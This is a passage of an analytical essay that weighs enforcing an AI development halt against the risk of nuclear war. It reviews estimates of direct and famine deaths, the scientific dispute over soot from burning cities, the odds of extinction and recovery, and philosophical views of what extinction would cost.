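Nine countries have about 12,000 nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia own nearly nine-tenths of them. A war would probably not use them all. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, defines a large war as one with 2,000 warheads, a moderate one as 400 and a small regional one as 150. Some earlier studies assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, but according to the review, it would more likely fire about half.

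A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that burns people and starts fires kilometers away. The shock wave that follows knocks down buildings and starts more fires, for instance by breaking gas lines. Radiation kills people nearby, and a bomb that explodes close to the ground also throws up radioactive dust, much of which falls on the surrounding area within a day. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of 15,000 tons of TNT (15 kilotons) and burned about 13 square kilometers. Many of today's warheads are several times as powerful.

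The most detailed death estimates come from a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues. They estimate that about 27 million people would die directly if India and Pakistan exploded 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities. If 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit the United States, Russia, China and several American allies, the estimate rises to 360 million direct deaths, about 5 percent of the world population the researchers assumed.

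Hunger could kill far more people than the explosions. In CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026*, the notice for a talk at Stanford University, the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon writes that environmental changes and the breakdown of society, which could together ruin agriculture, might kill ten times as many people as the explosions, and fallout a tenth as many.

### From burning cities to lost harvests

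Nuclear winter is global cooling and crop failure caused by soot from burning cities. When many fires in a city merge, they can form a firestorm, a single column of hot air that draws in wind from every side. Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden all had firestorms in the Second World War. The column carries soot upward, and how long the soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but the stratosphere, which begins between 10 and 19 kilometers up depending on latitude, is above the weather. Sunlight also heats the black particles there and lifts them higher, so they can spread around the world and block sunlight for years.

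Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, simulated a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, the Earth's average surface temperature fell by more than 8°C. During the last ice age, the world was about 5°C colder than it is now. Coupe told the science magazine Eos that around 75 percent less sunlight would reach the ground, and the magazine reported that rainfall would drop by about 58 percent.

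Harvests would then fail in many countries at once, and governments with food would be tempted to restrict exports. Several rice exporters did this in 2007 and 2008, when the shortage was far smaller.

### The famine estimates

Xia and colleagues modeled the effects of six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. They fed the temperature, rain and sunlight from a climate model into two other models, one that simulates the growth of maize, rice, soybeans, wheat and grass, and one that estimates ocean fish catches. They then calculated how much food each country would have in the second year after the war, when stored food would have run out.

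They assumed that international food trade would stop completely. For the estimates below, they also assumed that people would eat half of the grain now fed to animals, and that each country would give as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to survive on, while everyone else got nothing and starved.

| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food | Share of population |
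|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| India–Pakistan | 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| India–Pakistan | 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| India–Pakistan | 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| India–Pakistan | 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
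| US–Russia | 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The percentages are shares of the 6.7 billion people in the study, which used food data from 2010. With eight billion people alive today, 80 percent would be 6.4 billion. Cutting household food waste to zero would save only about 260 million people in the worst case.

In the smallest war, the end of trade does more harm than the cold. Crop production falls by 7 percent, the largest drop since records began in 1961. But because people eat half of the grain that would have fed livestock, the world has about 13 percent more food for people than it had in 2010. The 255 million people starve because countries with a surplus no longer export it.

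In the largest war, crop production would fall by around 90 percent. The food left for people would be less than a quarter of the 2010 supply. An equal share would be too little for anyone to live on for long, so rationing could save some people only by giving others nothing.

Some of these scenarios are probably too large. India and Pakistan have about 350 weapons between them, not 500, and 4,400 warheads is more than twice the number in the National Academies' large-war scenario. The study also leaves out many ways farmers could adapt, but it omits shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination and ultraviolet damage too, which would make the famine worse.

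### Whether cities would produce that much soot

Researchers disagree most about how much soot the explosions would send into the stratosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares two studies of the same hypothetical war, in which each country explodes fifty 15-kiloton bombs. Both studies used the same climate model. Mills and colleagues (2014) assumed that the fires would lift 5 million tonnes of soot to heights of roughly 9 to 13 kilometers. They found the coldest average temperatures in a thousand years, growing seasons up to 40 days shorter, and effects that could last more than two decades.

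Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, got a much milder result in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They simulated the fires instead of assuming how high the soot would go. The fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than Mills had assumed, but most of it stayed low enough for rain to remove. The effect on global temperature was small and lasted no more than about five years. When they put 5 million tonnes at the height Mills had used, they got a climate effect similar to his. So the two groups disagree mainly about how much soot the fires would lift that high.

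Alan Robock, a Rutgers climate scientist, and two colleagues replied in 2019 that the simulated Los Alamos fire was too weak to be a worst case. Reisner's group had modeled a generic suburb of Atlanta. Robock calculated that the target area held 0.14 grams of burnable material per square centimeter, whereas a firestorm needs at least 4. The simulated air was dry and stable, so no clouds formed over the fire. Such clouds can push smoke much higher because condensing water releases heat. The simulation also covered only 40 minutes, but the fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours.

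Reisner's group answered with new simulations in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* Raising the fuel to 4 grams per square centimeter roughly doubled the soot. Raising it to 72 grams, near the top of the estimates for Indian and Pakistani cities, multiplied the soot by only about six, because the fire ran short of oxygen. They also said they had overstated the soot from the start by assuming that all the burned fuel became soot. They conceded that their simulations had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in cities built mostly of concrete, where the blast would leave smoldering rubble. Nagasaki had no firestorm either, probably because of its hills. They agreed that the heat released by clouds needed more research.

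Reisner's group has the better method because it simulates the fire instead of assuming where the smoke goes. But Robock's criticism of the original test is convincing, and the reply does not fully answer it, because a simulation without clouds may omit much of what lifts the smoke. Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, also modeled individual fires and then the climate. Their results depended heavily on how much burnable material a city contains, which nobody has measured well for modern cities.

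Evidence from past fires is inconclusive. American attacks burned 461 square kilometers in 69 Japanese cities between February and August 1945, according to Robock and Zambri, but those fires probably produced too little soot for any cooling to stand out from ordinary weather. Smoke from large forest fires in Canada and Australia has recently risen into the stratosphere and stayed there for months, but it contained at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in Xia's smallest war scenario.

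*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) observes that the dispute has followed institutional lines since the 1980s, with weapons laboratories tending to find small effects and universities and civilian agencies tending to find large ones. Anyone planning a first strike has a reason to want nuclear winter to be false, because if it is real, even a successful strike could starve the country that launched it. Many of the university scientists have a political aim too, which is disarmament. None of this shows who is right about smoke. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) makes the more useful complaint that the Los Alamos data and code are hard to obtain, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculations. But it also points out that a small group of researchers produced most of the alarming results, often from the same simulations.

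The Los Alamos results do not rule out famine after a war between the United States and Russia. If only a tenth of the 150 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, that would still be close to Xia's 16-million-tonne case, in which 14 percent of people starved. Famine would be negligible only if nearly all the soot stayed below the stratosphere or the fires produced far less of it. Reisner has argued for something close to this. In a 2019 seminar that Hess describes, he reported that his simulations produced no firestorm over Los Angeles or Chicago, even with a 100-kiloton bomb.

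### Newer research

The National Academies' review was meant to help settle such questions, but its committee did no modeling of its own, left out fallout and did not estimate deaths. The committee found the largest uncertainties in the first and last steps of the analysis, how cities burn and how people and economies would react, and warned that errors accumulate from one step to the next. It called for several groups to run different models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists do for global warming. According to Toon, no federal agency has yet set up a research program.

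The United Nations is preparing its first broad study of the subject since 1988. The General Assembly voted in December 2024 to create an independent scientific panel, whose report is due in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* reports that the 21 experts have divided the work among seven groups. Before the panel had done its work, one member, Tomonaga, told reporters that he hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race," a stronger claim than any of the famine estimates support.

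Other researchers have found more ways a war could do harm. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, describes simulations in which a small war in the tropics damages the ozone layer as much as a larger one farther north. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, and *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that an India–Pakistan war would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, too few to change d noticeably. Damage to food and water systems could matter much more. Jehn cites research finding that a lack of fertilizer and pesticides could cut farm output by up to 70 percent, partly on top of the losses from cold. Jehn also cites a 2026 study in which deeper frost disrupts drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

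The political scientist Nick Ritchie argues in NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* that even a limited exchange could cause failures in food, power, trade and finance far from any explosion, and could overwhelm governments when people needed them most. Speakers at a June 2026 meeting described in Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) made a similar argument about supply chains and warned that losses of fish would limit how much seafood could replace lost crops. Such failures are hard to model, so death estimates usually leave them out.

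### What people could do to prevent famine

Starvation would not begin immediately, because the world stores enough food for about three-quarters of a year. That gives governments some time to change what people grow and eat. They could slaughter most livestock and give people the grain the animals would have eaten, move cold-tolerant crops toward the equator, build simple greenhouses and grow seaweed. Factories could make protein from microbes that live on gas, or sugar from wood and other plant fiber, without much sunlight.

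Xia found that after a smaller war, even one that produced 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food evenly around the world. The table, by contrast, lists 2.5 billion deaths from starvation for the same war.

After a full exchange, there would be too little ordinary food to feed everyone, even if countries shared it. Jehn cites a 2024 study by Rivers and colleagues, which found that countries could prevent many, potentially all, of the famine deaths if trade continued and they adapted quickly on a huge scale. Much of this research comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a group that promotes emergency foods and helped with Jehn's paper. Some of it is also untested, because scientists have never calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter, and the first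 trials in growth chambers are still under way.

Jehn sees no physical or technical barrier to feeding everyone. Cooperation is the harder problem, and he says almost nobody has studied how countries could keep trading after a nuclear war. Exporters would have to sell food while their own citizens feared hunger, and poor countries would need a lot of aid. A full exchange would also destroy much of the industry needed to make fertilizer and emergency food, and sea ice might close important ports.

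The chance of such cooperation depends on who fought. If North Korea had fired a few bombs after an enforcement strike, the great powers would still have working governments and factories and would already be allies in the halt, so they could probably organize relief. If the allies had fought Russia or China, the countries with the most to contribute would be in ruins and might still be at war. Adaptation is therefore a good reason to lower d for a limited exchange but a much weaker one for a full exchange.

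### Values for d

The values below are rough. For a limited exchange, the low value is based on a few bombs killing about 4 million people without affecting the climate. The middle value is based on the direct deaths in the war with 100 small bombs that Xia modeled, with little famine. Reisner has estimated that nuclear weapons would have to hit at least 50 to 100 cities in one region to change the climate much, and North Korea has only about 50 bombs, though American retaliation could add more. The high value includes the famine deaths in the smallest war Xia modeled.

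For a full exchange, the low value counts only the 360 million direct deaths. This would be the total if Los Alamos were right about soot and society held together. The high value is Xia's estimate of 80 percent. The middle value is roughly the average of the two, treating them as equally likely.

The table uses the earlier assumption about the danger AI poses to survivors, and "None" again means the halt is the better choice no matter how likely the war is.

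| Exchange | d | Break-even risk at p = 1%, r = 10% | At p = 10%, r = 30% | At p = 95%, r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited, low | 0.05% | None | None | None |
| Limited, middle | 0.4% | 25% | None | None |
| Limited, high | 4% | 2.5% | 81% | None |
| Full, low | 5% | 2.0% | 65% | None |
| Full, middle | 40% | 0.25% | 8.1% | None |
| Full, high | 80% | 0.13% | 4.0% | None |

The earlier middle guesses gave enforcement a 0.27 percent chance of causing a full exchange. Someone with a p of 1 percent could accept that risk if d were 5 percent but not if it were 80 percent, and the decision is very close at 40 percent, so it matters to them whether Robock or Reisner is right about soot. Someone with a p of 10 percent could accept the same risk at every value of d in the table. The soot dispute matters to them only if war is much more likely, as in the high guesses, which put the chance of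 a full exchange at about 14 percent. They could accept that risk if the war killed 5 percent of people but not if it killed 40 percent. For someone close to Yudkowsky's view, the halt has the better expected value even if war is certain, unless the war would kill more than about 90 percent of people, so they can ignore the dispute.

Limited exchanges hardly affect these results. On the middle guesses, enforcement has about a 0.9 percent chance of causing a limited exchange, more than three times the chance of a full one. But it adds only about 300,000 expected deaths from limited exchanges, compared with about 8.6 million from full ones. A government could therefore avoid most of these expected deaths by preventing escalation to a full exchange. Preventing the first nuclear explosion would also prevent that escalation.

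### What "survivable" leaves out

A "survivable" nuclear war would kill 3.2 billion people, according to the middle estimate for a full exchange. Calling such a war survivable to make it sound tolerable is misleading, even if the word is accurate. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports on a recent comparison of 17 threats to human health by a public health commission organized by The Lancet, a medical journal. Nuclear war, including the famine that would follow, ranked at the top alongside malicious use of AI.

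Many of the people killed would be in countries with no part in the dispute. In Xia's largest India–Pakistan war, if farmers kept feeding livestock as they do now, the soot would cut the food supply by 22 percent in India and 20 percent in Pakistan, but by 86 percent in the United States and 84 percent in China. Crops in colder countries are closer to the temperature at which they fail. African and Middle Eastern countries that import much of their food would suffer badly from the end of trade, even where their own harvests survived. Nearly everyone in the world would be exposed to this risk, and whether anyone may impose it on people who never agreed to it is a separate moral question.

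Supporters of enforcement can reply that AI extinction would kill all of these people too, along with everyone who would have survived the war. They are right that extinction would be the worse disaster, and the formula already counts every death from the war, wherever it happens.

But if p is 10 percent, about 90 of every 100 people killed in the war would have escaped AI extinction even without a halt. At the middle value of d, that is 2.9 billion people.

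## Whether humanity would survive a nuclear war and recover

If a full nuclear exchange killed 80 percent of humanity, the highest of the famine estimates, about 1.6 billion people would still be alive. Yudkowsky's ranking of the two disasters depends on what would happen to these survivors. If they all died within a few years, the war would be as final as AI extinction. If they lived but never rebuilt, or rebuilt under a tyranny that never ended, the war might be nearly as bad. The variable x is the probability that a nuclear war would end humanity or permanently ruin its future.

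### Estimates of the chance of extinction

The best-known estimate is from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that his 2020 book *The Precipice* put the chance that nuclear war and the famine after it end humanity within a century at 1 in 1,000. Ord later explained that he had used two working assumptions: a nuclear war was about ten times as likely to destroy civilization everywhere as to kill everyone directly, and survivors of such a collapse would have a 90 percent chance of recovering. Direct extinction and failed recovery therefore each contribute about 1 in 2,000 to his estimate. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that his numbers show only the right order of magnitude.

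Ord's figure covers a century in which there may be no nuclear war, whereas x applies only once the war has started, so x must be higher. If the chance of a large war this century were 5 percent, his estimate would imply an x of 2 percent.

Forecasters' answers imply a similar number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.01 percent chance that nuclear war would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2050, and the median nuclear specialist gave 0.12 percent. In the institute's later survey, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and experts gave 5 percent. Dividing each group's first figure by its second gives the chance that such a catastrophe would cause extinction, which is about 1 percent for superforecasters and 2.4 percent for experts. The calculation is rough because the two studies used different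 groups and slightly different dates.

It also fits poorly with what the forecasters wrote. Many of them thought that even the worst nuclear war could hardly reduce humanity below 5,000, and some pointed out that Antarctica alone has about that many people in summer. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who has worked on nuclear winter, gave a much lower estimate, guessing that a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere would have a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone.

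Vasco Grilo, who has done contract work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, gives a still lower estimate. In the comments on *The Precipice Revisited*, he puts the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year, roughly 840,000 times lower than the annual risk he attributes to Ord. His estimate is the geometric mean of two figures. The first, about 1 in 1.8 billion, is the product of three probabilities: a 1.31 percent chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.22 percent chance that the world then grows too little food for everyone even if it is shared equally, and a one in a million chance that such a shortage kills everybody. The second figure is far smaller and is based on the death tolls of past wars. An ordinary average of the two would be about 47 times as high as the geometric mean.

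The one-in-a-million estimate matters most for x, and it has a weak basis. Grilo gets it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. But that lifespan gives an average risk over all years, and in most years a species is not starving. The same reasoning gives humanity a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in an ordinary year, which would mean that a worldwide famine adds no risk. Grilo replies that people normally produce far more food than they need, so only a severe shortage would put them in the position of an ordinary wild mammal. That is a reason to think people are safer than other mammals in a normal year, but it doesn't show how dangerous the famine would be.

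Believing a number this small also requires great confidence in the model behind it. Someone who sees even a 10 percent chance that the true risk is 1 in 100,000 should put the overall risk at no less than 1 in a million. One of Grilo's critics in *The Precipice Revisited* gives human height as an example. A bell curve with an average of 172 centimeters and a standard deviation of 8 makes a man of 242 centimeters practically impossible, yet the critic would not bet against one at a million to one. He is right, because the American Robert Wadlow was 272 centimeters tall. Grilo's number is too small to believe, though he is probably right that forecasters are reluctant to write very small numbers.

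### Why some people would probably survive

The most thorough argument for survival comes from the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, who studied in 2020 whether the survivors of a collapse of civilization would soon die out. She imagines a war that kills 90 percent of people, wrecks infrastructure and causes a nuclear winter, and finds it very unlikely that the remaining 800 million would all die. In a worse case, where biological weapons are also used and 800,000 people survive, she still considers extinction fairly unlikely. She thinks it becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

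Her main reason is that a war would affect some places less than others. Most of the targets and the worst of the cold would be in the Northern Hemisphere. Even in Xia's largest war scenario, Australia's output of major crops and fish would be about 24 percent higher than usual in the second year. In Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, a podcast interview, she adds that people in places like New Zealand could fish, eat seaweed and grow potatoes. She also thinks that if 99 percent of people died suddenly, the rest could live on stored food for years.

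Most city dwellers have never grown their own food, and not knowing how to get food can be fatal. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped explorers slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But between one and two billion people alive today are subsistence farmers, many of them far from any likely target.

Humanity could also continue from a very small group. Rodriguez estimates that this would take at least 100 to 1,000 people, and notes that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

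She then calculates the chance that every group of survivors would die out. If 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 45 percent, though it is hard to see why groups that large would be so likely to die out.

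This calculation treats the groups' fates as independent, and Rodriguez warns that it underestimates the danger if they are not. For example, if there were a 2 percent chance that a single cause would kill every group, extinction would be at least 2 percent likely no matter how many groups there were.

An engineered disease is the most plausible way for a nuclear war to lead to extinction. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long argued that nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly, fears that a state with a secret biological weapons program might release its whole arsenal in an all-out war. Shulman gave no evidence when Grilo asked for it, and a secret program would leave little to find. Scattered survivors would have some protection because a disease needs contact to spread. But Rodriguez lists among her main uncertainties whether groups that avoided each other out of fear would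 become too small to last.

Future arsenals could also be much larger. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, points out that the world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the peak of the Cold War and could now afford far more. He puts the full cost of a land-based missile and its warhead at $50 million to $100 million. At the higher price, one year of American military spending, then over $700 billion, would pay for 7,000 of them. *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* itself limits its conclusion to present weapons. Whether humanity would survive a nuclear war during a decades-long halt to AI development would therefore depend on the arsenals that existed by then.

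### What rebuilding would take

After a nuclear war, humanity could survive for thousands of years without ever regaining modern technology, and an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption might eventually wipe it out. In that case, the war would have determined humanity's fate even though people survived it.

Rodriguez examined this possibility in a rough draft released in 2022, warning that parts of it were probably wrong. Farming would have to come first. Survivors would need seeds and tools, and they could get nitrogen from manure, potassium from wood ash and phosphorus from crushed bones. Making the phosphorus easier for plants to absorb would require sulfuric acid, and therefore some chemistry. One farm worker could then feed five other people, who would be free to work metal, build machines or teach.

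Industry also needs energy, and people have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. But survivors would have things their ancestors lacked, including books, scrap steel, plastic and engines to take apart. Books in damp climates would rot within years, although those in dry places might last for centuries.

Much of the knowledge needed to run a modern economy is spread across many people and books. No single person knows how to run a power grid, as Rodriguez tells Wiblin and Harris, and advanced electronics would be among the hardest things to make again. Having an example to copy doesn't always help. Roman concrete buildings stood all over Europe for centuries before anybody used concrete that way again. Copying worked much better for Japan in the nineteenth century, when it sent people abroad to study foreign machines and industrialized very quickly, but the Japanese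 could question living engineers.

People in several parts of the world invented farming independently after the last ice age, so its return seems almost certain in a suitable climate. The industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think Rome or Song dynasty China came close to having one, while others think eighteenth-century Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Rodriguez's best guess is that such conditions arise once every 10,000 years, and she expects leftover goods and knowledge to make recovery 3 to 90 times faster. She estimates that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. Natural disasters rarely wipe out a species like ours over periods that long, so she puts the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 percent.

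Those odds are too favorable because they count only natural disasters that might kill people before they finish rebuilding, and leave out other reasons they might never finish. By 2022, Rodriguez herself had become more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews from a career-advice charity, Ord says that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9 percent and others at 10 percent, based on very little information. He finds the pessimists hard to believe because civilization arose independently more than five times. David Denkenberger, who studies food supplies after disasters, is also optimistic, but he says recovery could go wrong if a disaster wiped out the grass family, which includes wheat and maize, or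 left people unwilling to trust anyone outside their own family.

Most of the discussion above concerns a world that has lost everything, and a nuclear war would probably be less destructive than that. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa have steelworks, universities and engineers, and none of them is an obvious target. If even one industrial country kept functioning, recovery would take decades rather than millennia. The population would also recover fairly soon, since at 1 percent growth a year, a world that had lost 80 percent of its people would return to its present size in about 160 years.

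### Who would shape the future afterward

A recovered civilization might be worse than the present one. For this reason, Shulman thinks that arguments about extinction leave out most of the long-term danger of nuclear war. In his scenario, described earlier, a war between NATO and Russia leaves China dominant just as powerful AI arrives. He fears that AI could then make one dictator's rule permanent. The scenario requires only that the war destroy some great powers and spare another, even without a severe nuclear winter.

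The philosopher William MacAskill discusses catastrophes short of extinction in his essay series *Better Futures*. He thinks the world is more democratic than it would probably be if history ran again, so a war that destroyed today's democracies might not lead to new ones. He also expects people after a catastrophe to be less trusting, less cooperative and less open to new moral ideas.

The argument about democracy is weaker than it looks. Australia, New Zealand, Chile and Uruguay are all democracies in the Southern Hemisphere, where people would have the best chance of surviving. Forms of democracy also seem to have arisen independently in ancient Greece, ancient India, among the Iroquois and in Tlaxcala in Mexico. The outcome would also depend on which countries had fought. In Yudkowsky's example of a strike on Russia, China is one of the allies, so it would not be a neutral power left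 to dominate the world afterward.

Supporters of an enforced halt can reply that AI extinction leaves nobody to govern. After a war, people could still overthrow a bad government or outlive it, and over thousands of years they might build something better than what they lost. This is a good reply if the alternative to war is certain extinction. It is less convincing against Shulman, because a dictatorship that AI had made permanent would also prevent people from building something better, and some people would consider it worse than extinction. And if p is 10 percent, the war would most likely damage a future that humanity would have had anyway.

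A permanent dictatorship could also arise without a nuclear war, since whoever wins a race to superintelligence might gain the power to impose one. So x should include only the increase in that risk caused by a war, which nobody has a good way to measure.

### Whether AI would kill the survivors later

x leaves out the possibility that survivors develop superintelligence themselves and lose control of it, because s covers that. A war might only postpone AI extinction, and how much the delay is worth depends on whose deaths one counts.

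In the case modeled on Yudkowsky's view of the danger, with p at 95 percent, a war that was certain to happen led to the deaths of 79 percent of people now alive, assuming that AI later killed nearly half of the war's survivors. If rebuilding took more than a century, practically everyone now alive would have died of other causes first, so s would be zero for them and the death toll would fall to 60 percent. But later generations would still be at risk. If humanity had a 95 percent chance of recovering and then faced the same 95 percent danger, the probability that AI would eventually cause extinction would be about 90 percent. The war would have killed billions of people and delayed extinction, but done little to prevent it.

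The delay might also be short. Computers and copies of AI models would survive in countries that had not been attacked, and after a limited exchange the AI industry might hardly slow down. In the earlier examples, survivors of a war faced the same danger from AI as people living under a halt that held. That assumption makes sense if North Korea fired a few bombs and the alliance still enforced the ban. But after a full exchange between great powers, the governments and inspectors that the halt depended on might be gone.

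Survivors of the war might take warnings about technology more seriously. They would know that a dispute over AI had killed billions, and a slow recovery would give them a long time to think about safety before they could build anything dangerous. But they might also be poorer, more frightened of each other and more eager for any weapon that would protect them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* suggests that a catastrophe's effects on political compromise and the safety of later technology might matter more than either the immediate harm or the small risk of extinction.

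The history of nuclear weapons supports both expectations. No government has used one in war since 1945, and the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki is surely part of the reason. But the generation that remembered those cities best also built tens of thousands more bombs. People learned to be careful about using the weapons without giving them up. That kind of caution would do little to protect people from superintelligence if, as Yudkowsky believes, merely building it is enough to kill everyone.

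Warnings about AI could also be forgotten. If recovery took 2,000 years, they would have to last as long as the textbooks that explained how to make a computer, and people would have a more obvious reason to copy the textbooks. Rodriguez tells Wiblin and Harris that her remaining worry is a cycle in which humanity recovers, fails to solve the problems that ruined it, and collapses again, until eventually it does not recover. A full nuclear exchange might well lower s for people now alive, but there is no good reason to expect s to be far from p for their descendants.

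### A range for x

The table gives rough values for a full exchange with arsenals of about today's size.

| How the war ruins the future | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies within a few decades | 0.001% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Civilization collapses everywhere and never recovers | 0.01% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Permanently worse government or values | 0.1% | 1.5% | 5% |
| **x** | **0.1%** | **2%** | **10%** |

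The low value for extinction is the bottom of Oman's range, and the high value is close to what the forecasters' answers imply. The second row is the chance of a worldwide collapse multiplied by the chance of never recovering from it: 1% × 1% for the low value, 4% × 10% for the middle and 10% × 30% for the high. The figures for government and values are guesses. x would be far lower after a limited exchange that left most of the world's industry and farming intact.

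Grilo would consider even the low column's estimates too high, while someone who doubted that civilization could recover would give an estimate well above 10 percent. Nobody has observed a worldwide collapse, and the few people who have studied the possibility often rely on each other's work. Three-quarters of the middle estimate comes from the risk of permanently worse government or values, for which there is the least evidence.

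## What extinction costs beyond the deaths of people now alive

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would agree that each is worse than the one before, but Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to say the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, but he thought the difference between 99 and 100 percent was "very much greater".

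His reason is the possible length of human history. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that whole history lasted a day, civilization so far would have taken a fraction of a second. If one percent of today's population, or 80 million people, survived and rebuilt, most of that history could still happen.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would regret the loss of all the happiness that future people could have had. The second group cares more about science, art and progress toward a just world, and would expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries. Someone can therefore accept Parfit's ranking without being a utilitarian, provided they think the survivors could recover.

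In *The Fate of the Earth*, the American writer Jonathan Schell (1982) separated the loss of the future from the deaths of the living. He imagined two cases: a nuclear war that killed billions of people but left a few million alive, and a substance that sterilized everyone but did no other harm. In the second case no one would die early, but the world would slowly empty. Schell called this death of mankind the "second death" and thought it in a sense an even greater loss than everyone dying early.

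Schell, arguing against running nuclear risks, feared that a nuclear war would make the Earth uninhabitable by destroying the ozone layer. That theory has not held up, according to a review of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books. Schell considered the stakes infinite, and since a fraction of infinity is still infinity, he concluded that nobody has a right to gamble with them. But enforcing a halt and not enforcing one both risk extinction, so his rule can't settle the choice without a comparison of the probabilities.

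### How most people answer

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put Parfit's question to 1,251 people in Britain. They replaced "nuclear war" with "catastrophe" and lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 percent to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Large majorities ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, and these participants then said which difference was greater. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions of the question, and later repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table gives the share who agreed with Parfit.

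| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe sterilizes people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors recover and humanity has a long, wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

As Parfit predicted, most participants disagreed with him. Oxford students agreed with him more often, at 37 percent in the plain version. Among people who considered reducing threats to humanity's existence the most important cause, 24 of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected in the plain version agreed with him.

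Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences, and the effect of the reminder supports this. But even after the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans disagreed with Parfit. They were not necessarily making a mistake, because if only deaths matter, killing the first 80 percent is four times as bad as killing the last 20. Participants who read the version with the wonderful future also read that the survivors would recover, so two things changed at once. Assuming recovery in effect sets x, the probability that the catastrophe permanently ruins humanity's future, to zero, but nobody can guarantee recovery after a nuclear war.

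### Two views of what is lost

On the person-affecting view, an outcome matters only for how it affects people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so by that standard it is 1.6 times as bad as a war that kills five billion.

That ratio may be slightly too low even if only the living count. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of the meaning in people's lives depends on others living after them. Someone looking for a cure for cancer would see less point in it if the world were certain to end in a century. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books sees this as a reason for the living to care about humanity's survival without weighing the happiness of people millions of years from now. But if an AI killed everyone without warning, nobody would be left to feel this loss, so the loss can't raise the ratio by much.

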